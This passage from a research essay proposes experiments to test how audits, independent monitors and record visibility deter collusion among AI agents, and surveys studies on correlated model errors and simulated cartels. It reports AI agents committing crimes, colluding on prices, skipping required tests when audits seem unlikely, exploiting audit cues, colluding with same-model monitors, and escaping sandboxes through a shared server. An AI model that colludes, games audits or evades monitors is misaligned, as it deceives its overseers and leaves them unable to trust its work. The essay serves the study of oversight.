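Bans have a similar weakness when applied to AI models. Idowu and colleagues imagine a developer that responds to a penalty on "Model A" by changing 1% of its parameters and releasing "Model A.1". There is no accepted standard for when a modified model becomes a new one. Human organizations are also banned for collusion. The World Bank, for example, barred the construction company Colas Madagascar from its projects for two years over collusion and fraud. Barred companies can reappear under new names too, but setting up a company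 takes longer than copying a model file.

Copying also makes a bad record more informative. A violation by one AI reviewer is a warning about every agent with the same model and instructions, whereas one human inspector's fraud is little evidence about the next inspector. The instructions matter as well as the model. Anchor committed 86% of the crimes in the simulated town, though every resident ran on the same model. A reputation system that tracked only the model would have counted Anchor's crimes against the other residents, and one that tracked only the name "Anchor" would have lost the record when somebody renamed the agent.

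Another option is to threaten people with penalties. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for Australia's industry department, recommends that an identifiable party answer for every agent's actions. A fine can deter a company even if it doesn't deter the company's agents. Idowu and colleagues worry that this could punish companies for behaviour they never programmed. The roads department's contractor is also liable for its crew's work, but it can question the crew and dismiss whoever laid the thin asphalt. A company that can't trace a violation to a particular agent or training decision may not know what to fix.

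### Ten copies are not ten possible informants

Large conspiracies among people are fragile because any member may talk. Suppose ten inspectors know about a fraud and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

If ten copies of one model replace them and always make the same choice, the chance of a report falls to 20%, even though the copies exchange no messages. If the copies share a single decision half the time and decide independently otherwise, the chance is about 55%. In all three cases, two agents report on average, but the copies' reports tend to come all together or not at all.

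Real copies of a model share some mistakes but not all. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested models in the cooperative card game Hanabi and found that three copies of a model were all wrong far more often than independent errors would predict. This is partly because some situations are hard for every model. After allowing for that and for the model's overall accuracy, copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were still all wrong 1.66 times as often as expected. Two less accurate models showed no such excess, so replacing reviewers with a more accurate model could make their remaining mistakes more alike.

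Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, compared more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *PACE* (2026) warns that mixing models does not guarantee independent errors and recommends measuring how much the errors overlap.

Agents that make the same mistakes do not necessarily share strategies. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents could coordinate in simple games with a partner they had never met. According to *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), leading models in that study coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models. But even copies sometimes chose different conventions, and telling agents that the same model was playing both roles made their coordination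 worse.

Similar decisions could also undermine leniency. In the example of two contractors racing to confess, each had to worry that the other would confess first. Copies that always choose alike will either both stay silent, with an expected gain of $10,000 each, or both confess, with an expected loss of $40,000 each. If they recognise this, they have good reason to stay silent. The coordination games suggest that current models do not reliably exploit their similarity in this way, but those games involved no penalties or confessions.

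### Harm without an agreement

Investigators of a human cartel look for meetings and messages that prove an agreement. But AI agents may all charge high prices because training gave each of them the same habit. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) trained language-model agents in simulated markets and found that training could produce agents that kept prices high out of habit, agents that were deterred from charging less, or agents that punished others for charging less. Investigators therefore can't tell from high prices alone whether any agent is enforcing them.

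The researchers tested this by copying the market and forcing one agent to deviate in one copy, for example by cutting its price. The other copy continued normally with the same random numbers, so a difference in the rivals' later behaviour could be traced to the deviation. If the rivals retaliate, they are enforcing the high price, but if they carry on unchanged, the price may just be a habit.

The remedy depends on whether the agents collude out of habit or because they fear retaliation. Hiding who cut the price could weaken retaliation, but it would not change a habit that persists without enforcement. Retraining the agents or changing their task would address the habit.

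### What overseers gain

Besides rerunning a situation easily, overseers of AI agents can keep much better records than auditors of people can. In the simulated town, witnesses' accounts proved 42% of reports, while a signed record of every action proved 92%. Agents other than Anchor committed 11 crimes in the runs with the signed record and 28 in the runs that relied on witnesses. However, the instructions in the signed-record runs also said that a reported crime was always proven, so this announcement may have mattered as much as the record. Crime did not change meaningfully when every action was signed but the record was not used for enforcement.

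Complete records don't protect against abuse if the wrong party controls them. In another experiment, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the residents among three organisations and let one of them run the town's only log. When that organisation cheated, it erased 71 crimes by its own agents, rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. When each organisation checked the records itself, the same tricks produced no crimes and no false convictions.

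The victims' agents kept complaining although the host rejected every complaint. They filed 3 on the first day and 24 on the second, while the crimes against them rose only from 11 to 21. The researchers had expected them to give up, as people might. An AI informant may therefore keep reporting where a truck driver would stop.

The strongest advantage is the ability to change what agents can do. When the town's software blocked every attempted crime, no crimes occurred in any run, regardless of Anchor's goals. But when the software capped the number of crimes, agents in one run switched from intimidation to punching after reaching the limit for intimidation. Two of the researchers designed the protocol behind this system and all three designed its rules, which gives them an interest in the result, though it is unsurprising that blocked actions don't happen. Software can block an approval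 that lacks a test log much more easily than it can detect a test that somebody has made too easy.

### How far do human institutions carry over?

Idowu and colleagues argue that principals can adapt the main human tools against collusion to AI agents. The best argument for this is that many of these tools never depended on human psychology. Sealed bids make it harder to watch a partner, separate auditors have less reason to hide a fault, and a penalty can outweigh a gain for any agent that pursues a score. In the simulated market, the fines that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues imposed sharply reduced severe collusion, which supports the last point.

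Reid and colleagues emphasise failures that arise because established practices assume human workers. Agents can act faster than a supervisor can intervene, their identities are temporary, and their messages may become unreadable to people. A department that hires 1,000 inspectors gets a mix of honest and dishonest ones, but 1,000 copies of an agent may all have the same weakness, and adding more supervisors of the usual kind would not solve that.

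The two views also overlap. Reid and colleagues accept that limited permissions, separation of duties, audit trails and checks on suppliers still apply to AI agents. Idowu and colleagues list copying, attribution and telling coordination from similarity as unsolved problems.

Idowu and colleagues want to make sanctions on agents credible, which would require stable identities and carefully chosen penalties. Reid and colleagues, by contrast, think deterrents such as dismissal and liability do not apply to agents, and put more weight on automatic controls and on holding people responsible.

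The experiments with fines suggest that a stable identity matters less than what the agent is trying to achieve. The fines reduced the profit that the simulated firms were pursuing at the time, so they could work without a lasting identity. Anchor kept its name throughout each run but continued to offend, because it was instructed to pursue conflict and still gained from crime. A stable identity becomes essential when the penalty comes later, as with a ban or a damaged reputation, because the agent that would suffer it may no longer exist.

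## What experiments would show which designs deter collusion?

The experiments closest to testing deterrence among AI agents each have an important limitation. The blackmail study tested single agents, the metal auction combined several measures, and the simulated market with fines did not measure collusion independently.

Some experiments are also too small. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) had two copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices for 300 rounds, with 20 runs under each set of instructions. On the profit scale that Lee and Park used, from 0 for competition to 1 for perfect collusion, the agents scored 0.44 without a warning and 0.28 when told they would be monitored. The margins of error are so wide that the warning could have removed most of the collusion or slightly increased it.

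### What a good test needs

Experimenters should randomly choose which groups get a new rule, and all agents in a group should work under the same rule. If only half the agents in a group expected audits, they could tell the others.

Researchers also need a measure of harm that does not depend on the monitor, like the one Olken had when engineers dug into the roads. A poorly chosen measure can make a failure look like a success. When the DeepSeek agents were instructed to avoid collusion, their profit score fell from 0.44 to 0.19, but their average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90, further above the competitive price of $1.47. The agents charged so much that they lost sales, so the firms earned less even though customers paid more.

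Experiments on collusion need to measure what agents do, not only what they say. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates among four GPT-5.2 agents and varied what the instructions said about observers. The agents' vocabulary grew more varied over a debate in every condition, by 24–25% when they were told that they were being evaluated and by 18% when they were told only that they had an audience. This shows that a sentence about observers can change the wording of messages. It doesn't show whether such a sentence deters misconduct, because the agents had no rule to break.

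Researchers should measure the main outcome on unaudited work, scored after the agents have finished, because audited work shows only how agents behave when an audit may be visible to them. They should also count violations that the audit does not cover, since agents may switch to those. Finally, they should count the useful cooperation that the rule prevents, because a design that ends collusion by stopping agents from helping each other may do more harm than good.

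Agents need enough time under the rule to learn whether audits happen and what consequences they have. Nobody should instruct the agents to collude, since Mohsin and Rahman found that a detector can pick up the instruction instead of the decision to collude. An honest agent must be able to follow the rule, and new agents should normally follow it. Cahyono tried two simulated markets and found neither usable, because new agents did not start out competing and collusion was indistinguishable from their ordinary behaviour. Collusion also should not be universal, since that can hide a partial effect, as could have happened with DeepSeek's pairs, which colluded in nearly every round.

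Finally, some agents should work without a partner. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave copies of one model a short personality questionnaire before and after 30 rounds of discussion about a budget. Their answers changed more than those of copies that received the same briefing but had no discussion. Copies that spent the 30 rounds writing to themselves showed about three-quarters of that extra change. A reviewer that grows careless over 40 tasks might likewise have done so alone, and without a solo comparison its carelessness would look like collusion.

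### How many groups are enough?

Suppose 60% of groups collude under the present rules, and researchers want to know whether a new audit lowers this to 45%. They accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect when there is none. They also want 80% power, meaning that if the fall is real, the experiment will detect it four times out of five. The number of groups needed under each rule is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55] / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170.

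The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a fall half as large, from 60% to 52.5%, takes about 680 groups under each rule.

A researcher might think that 43 groups of four would do, since they contain 172 agents. But agents in a group influence one another, so the second, third and fourth add little information. If a group has m agents, N agents are worth only

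N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Here ρ is 0 if agents resemble their teammates no more than they resemble anyone else, and 1 if teammates always act alike. With ρ at 0.8, the 172 agents are worth about 51. The experiment would then detect the fall from 60% to 45% only about a third of the time. Worse, a researcher who analysed the agents as if they were independent would announce an effect in about 29% of experiments in which the audit did nothing.

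Zheng and colleagues avoided this mistake by counting 13 groups rather than 104 agents. In each of their two scenarios, they compared eight groups whose agents had talked and five whose agents had not. In one scenario, every group that had talked changed more than every group that had not. Only one of the 1,287 ways of dividing 13 groups into eight and five produces that result, so chance is unlikely to explain it. A few groups can be enough to show a large effect, but a principal choosing between two reasonable audit rules will probably see a smaller one, which takes more groups to detect.

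Groups can also fail to be independent of each other. OpenAI launched its ExploitGym agents as separate runs, but about 1,200 of them became one group when they found a shared server. Counting the agents is also difficult. According to Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), an investigation called Swarm Traces found 7,905 names for them because they kept renaming themselves.

Repeating one set-up many times creates a similar problem. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how opinions converge in groups of agents, made 468 runs from three random seeds, which fixed details such as the agents' starting opinions. The paper therefore says its tests show that the result is consistent across its set-ups, not that it generalises. An experiment on code review should likewise draw its 170 groups from many programs, or its results may apply only to one program's tests.

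### A common set-up for three proposals

Nobody has run the three experiments proposed here. All of them could use a simulated version of the software company, with groups of four agents that write code and review one another's changes. A rule requires reviewers to run the tests before approving a change. Every reviewer has the access and time to do so, but running the tests uses computing budget.

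The agents have instructions to follow the rules and earn as many points as they can. Skipping the tests earns the reviewer and the author 4 points each. If an audit finds the violation, each loses 20 points, so skipping raises their expected scores whenever the chance of an audit is below 20%.

Each group works through 40 changes in four blocks of ten and keeps its memory throughout. The agents receive audit findings and penalties only at the end of each block. Nobody audits the last block, and the agents cannot discover this while working on it. A program they cannot access records which tests they ran, and the researchers use that record to score every group's last block.

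A group counts as colluding if at least two of its agents approved each other's changes in that block without running the tests. To measure harm, the researchers run separate hidden tests on the approved code and count the faults. They also count false entries in the work log, which the audits do not cover. Finally, they count correct changes finished, good changes rejected and useful warnings sent. In other runs, agents review changes from a scripted author that never reviews theirs. If the agents skip the tests just as often in these runs, an exchange of favours is probably not the cause.

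A pilot should check that roughly 60% of groups collude without audits. The researchers should then name their main comparisons before the main experiment. With ten unplanned, independent comparisons at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one shows an effect by luck.

### Proposal 1: audit probability and audit recognition

This experiment separately varies the audit probability that the agents are told (5% or 40%), the true probability (5% or 40%), and whether the agents can recognise an audit. That makes eight arms, or versions of the rules. A ninth arm has no audits and states the rule without mentioning them. With 170 groups in each arm, the experiment needs 1,530 groups.

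The agents can always see a logging setting. In the recognisable arms, it is on for 90% of audited changes and 10% of the others. In the unrecognisable arms, it is on equally often overall but at random, so agents learn nothing from it. With a true audit probability of 40%, the cue formula gives a probability of about 7% when the informative setting is off, well below the 20% needed to deter agents that calculate. With the uninformative setting, the probability stays at 40%. In the last block, the setting is on as often as it would be for unaudited changes in that arm.

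By then, groups with a true audit probability of 40% will have seen an average of 12 audits. Groups with a true probability of 5% will have seen one or two on average, and about a fifth of them will have seen none.

| Comparison in the last block | If agents learn the real risk | If agents trust the stated figure | If the warning is only a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| True 40% against true 5%, uninformative setting | Less collusion at 40% | No difference | No difference |
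| Stated 40% against stated 5% | Little difference | Less collusion at 40% | No difference |
| Informative against uninformative setting, true 40% | More collusion with the informative setting | No difference | No difference |
| Stated and true 5% against no mention of audits | Little difference | Little difference | Less collusion with the warning |

The first row tests whether random audits deter collusion through the expected penalty. Combining the two stated probabilities gives 340 groups on each side of the comparison. If both sides collude equally often, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, small enough to rule out a 15-point fall and refute the claim for these agents at this penalty. Having 340 groups per combination is also enough to detect whether audit recognition shrinks the effect of a higher audit rate by 15 points. If agents collude no more with the informative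 setting, audit recognition matters less than the formula implies, perhaps because agents miss or ignore the cue.

Comparing the first block with the last would show whether agents trust the announcement at first and then learn from experience. The stated figure is false in half the main arms. This is acceptable in a simulation with agents that keep no memory of it, but a company should not try it with agents doing real work, because they may need to trust the company's next warning.

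*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) has already compared a warning with a change in payoffs. When two DeepSeek agents set prices, a written warning lowered them, but not to the competitive level. Subtracting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding a third competitor that priced at random lowered them most. Garra compared averages from 21 separate runs for each prompt, which is the right unit of analysis. But the damages were deducted as an average cost rather than imposed through audits that might or might not happen, so the agents had no audits to recognise or predict.

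### Proposal 2: an independent monitor

The Gujarat experiment could not separate the effects of its reforms, but a simulation can separate some of them. In the simulation, each group gets a fifth agent as its monitor, which checks approvals and reports violations. The simulation varies whether the monitor runs on the same model as the group, whether the group or a lottery chooses it, and whether anyone re-checks its work. Testing all eight combinations requires 1,360 groups.

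Before each block, the group or the lottery picks the monitor from several candidates whose records show how many violations they reported in practice work. Every monitor earns the same points for each block it works, so a monitor gains by being lenient only when the group chooses. In the re-checked arms, a program reruns the tests on a random 20% of changes after each of the first three blocks, and the monitor loses points for violations it did not report.

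A monitor that runs on a different model from the agents might catch more collusion simply because its model is better at monitoring. To control for this, researchers should use two models, A and B. Half the groups of agents run on A and half on B, and each model monitors both kinds of group equally often. If A is the better monitor, it then improves the results for same-model and different-model monitoring alike.

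A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents it checks may do worse because it is lenient or because it misses the same faults they do. The evidence for leniency is mixed. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three AI judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decided whether AI reviewers had found errors planted in scientific papers. The judges did not favour reviewers that ran on their own company's models enough to inflate the results. However, they had no continuing relationship with the reviewers and gained nothing by favouring them.

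Using a different model may not eliminate shared mistakes either. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairs of models judged the same claims. Pairs from different model families made less correlated errors but still had a shared blind spot.

To learn whether a monitor passed violations out of leniency or because it cannot detect them, the researchers can show each one to a fresh copy of the monitor, with strangers' names on the work. If the copy reports the violation, the original was probably lenient. If the copy passes it too, the monitor probably cannot detect it. The shared-error study suggests also presenting a claim and its opposite separately. A monitor that accepts both "this reviewer ran the required tests" and "this reviewer did not" must be wrong about one of them.

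If letting groups choose their monitors corrupts monitoring, those groups will increasingly choose lenient ones, and collusion will rise from block to block. If collusion stays as low as in groups with a lottery, the case for random assignment fails in this setting. If monitors from the other model let through just as much collusion, paying for a second model does not improve deterrence. If re-checks reduce collusion as much in groups that choose their monitors as in groups that do not, Duflo and colleagues' argument that re-checks depend on random assignment does not hold for AI agents.

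Researchers should also count the good changes that the monitor wrongly reports. If re-checks lead to penalties only for missed violations, the monitor has a reason to report everything.

### Proposal 3: who sees the record, and who may talk

The third experiment gives the same record of tests, approvals and penalties to an overseer, to the teammates, to both or to neither. Half the groups in each condition have a chat channel, which again makes eight arms and 1,360 groups. The overseer reads the record at the end of each of the first three blocks, can reject changes that broke the rule and takes 20 points from each agent involved. An overseer without the record sees only the finished code. The instructions name only those who read the record, if anyone does, and never assure agents that nobody is looking.

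| Who sees the record | If an overseer deters | If examples spread cheating | If teammates keep one another honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Overseer only | Less collusion | No change | No change |
| Teammates only | No change | More collusion | Less collusion |
| Both | Less collusion | More than with overseer only | Less than with overseer only |

More than one of these may happen at once, so a condition in which both the agents and the overseer see the record is worth including. The overseer's penalties might stop the agents from copying a cheat, or the agents might learn from the record which violations the overseer misses.

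The advice to show detailed records only to an overseer would be wrong if groups monitored this way colluded as often as groups whose records nobody saw. It would also need changing if groups colluded less when teammates saw the record. If showing the record only to an overseer reduced collusion but left many more changes unfinished, a company would have to weigh the reduction in collusion against the unfinished work.

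Chat could increase or reduce collusion, because agents can use it to agree to skip the tests or, like some of Vaid's agents, to warn one another against cheating. Without chat, agents can still leave notes in code comments or shared files. The researchers should therefore read those files afterwards and use the test records to measure the main outcome. If groups without chat collude just as often, removing chat has not deterred collusion and has left fewer messages for a monitor to read.

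Follow-up runs could start from saved histories of groups that have already colluded. Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying episodes with communication disturbed or partly removed to see whether the coordination persists. Comparing runs that start from the same history usually reduces the effect of luck, but ten replays of one history still count as one group.

### From simulation to live work

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls simulation "the workhorse of pre-deployment testing" because it lets researchers watch agents interact over time without real consequences. But agents may behave differently when they suspect they are in a simulation, so researchers should use the results to choose which designs to try in live work.

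Suppose a company wants to put all 40 of its teams of agents under random audits. It could introduce the audits in stages, using a lottery to pick ten more teams each month, and compare the teams that have started with those still waiting. Teams that share a memory or a code base should start together, or news of the audits will reach those still waiting.

However, a simple comparison of 20 teams with 20 others would reliably detect only a drastic fall in collusion, such as from 60% of teams to 20%. Following the same teams for months would help somewhat. Collusion is probably also much rarer in real deployments than in a simulation built to tempt agents. Detecting a fall from 2% of teams to 1% would take about 2,300 teams under each rule, so several companies might have to pool their results.

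Customers should know if a trial could change how carefully anyone checks their software, and be able to refuse. Employees should know if the records expose their own work. No team should have weaker safeguards during the trial than before, so the waiting teams keep their existing monitoring and the trial only adds to it. A live trial can vary the true audit rate but should not misstate it in announcements.

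Containment protects both outsiders and the experiment. ControlAI, a campaign group cited by Apart Research, says OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations affected by its agents. Simulated groups should have no real credentials, no open internet access and no shared server through which they could find one another. If a group tries to leave its environment, the researchers should stop it and count the attempt as a result, because excluding such attempts would make the rule that produced the most of them look safer than it was.

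For outsiders to judge the findings, companies would have to disclose more than they usually do:

- the number of independent groups under each rule, including those stopped or excluded
- the true audit rates, and what the agents were told
- the models used, and whether their training had penalised what monitors found in their reasoning
- violations found by the independent measure, set beside the monitor's alarms and false alarms
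- how often the agents suspected a test in live work as well as in tests
- the effects on finished work and on violations outside the audit

Whoever runs these experiments should not publish everything at once. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that companies prove their pricing agents behave well before using them, and argues that the tests must stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers can't optimise models to pass them. A company could deposit its tasks and audit cues with an outside evaluator, publish the plan and the results, and keep the transcripts out of later training data.

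### Who might pay for it

Cost is not the main obstacle to the simulations. Garra's experiments cost about $100 in total, though agents that write and test code would use far more computation. If one group's 40 changes cost $20, the 4,250 groups in the three proposals would cost $85,000, not counting the solo runs and researchers' time.

Several funders now support research on groups of AI agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announces a funding call worth up to $10 million from the company and its partners. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* offers one- to two-year grants of up to $300,000, or up to $1 million for larger projects. Applications closed on 8 August 2026, and decisions are due in the autumn.

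In its call *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, Schmidt Sciences identifies the lack of realistic, reproducible test environments as the main bottleneck. It asks for environments that can safely contain dangerous group behaviour and for ways to tell when simulation results will hold in real use. It also seeks methods to "detect, attribute, discourage, and control" unsafe behaviour, and tools for deciding what to reveal to which agents. The third proposal would fit that last request closely. Schmidt Sciences does not specifically ask for randomized trials of audit rates or of monitors' independence, but such trials could fit its interest in mechanisms that prevent collusion.

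Other programmes concentrate on tools and detection. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a British government programme of nearly £50 million, whose projects include secure protocols and sandboxes for agents. Its tools and agents will also compete in an arena while under attack, which could test whether monitoring still works against determined opponents. The Foresight Institute lists a past project on whether agents can collude through hidden messages while an overseer watches. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* describes one researcher's plan for a test environment with decoy agents that probe for collusion. The decoys could show which agents accept an offer to collude. To measure deterrence as well, the researcher would have to randomly assign groups of agents to different audit rules and compare how often they accept.
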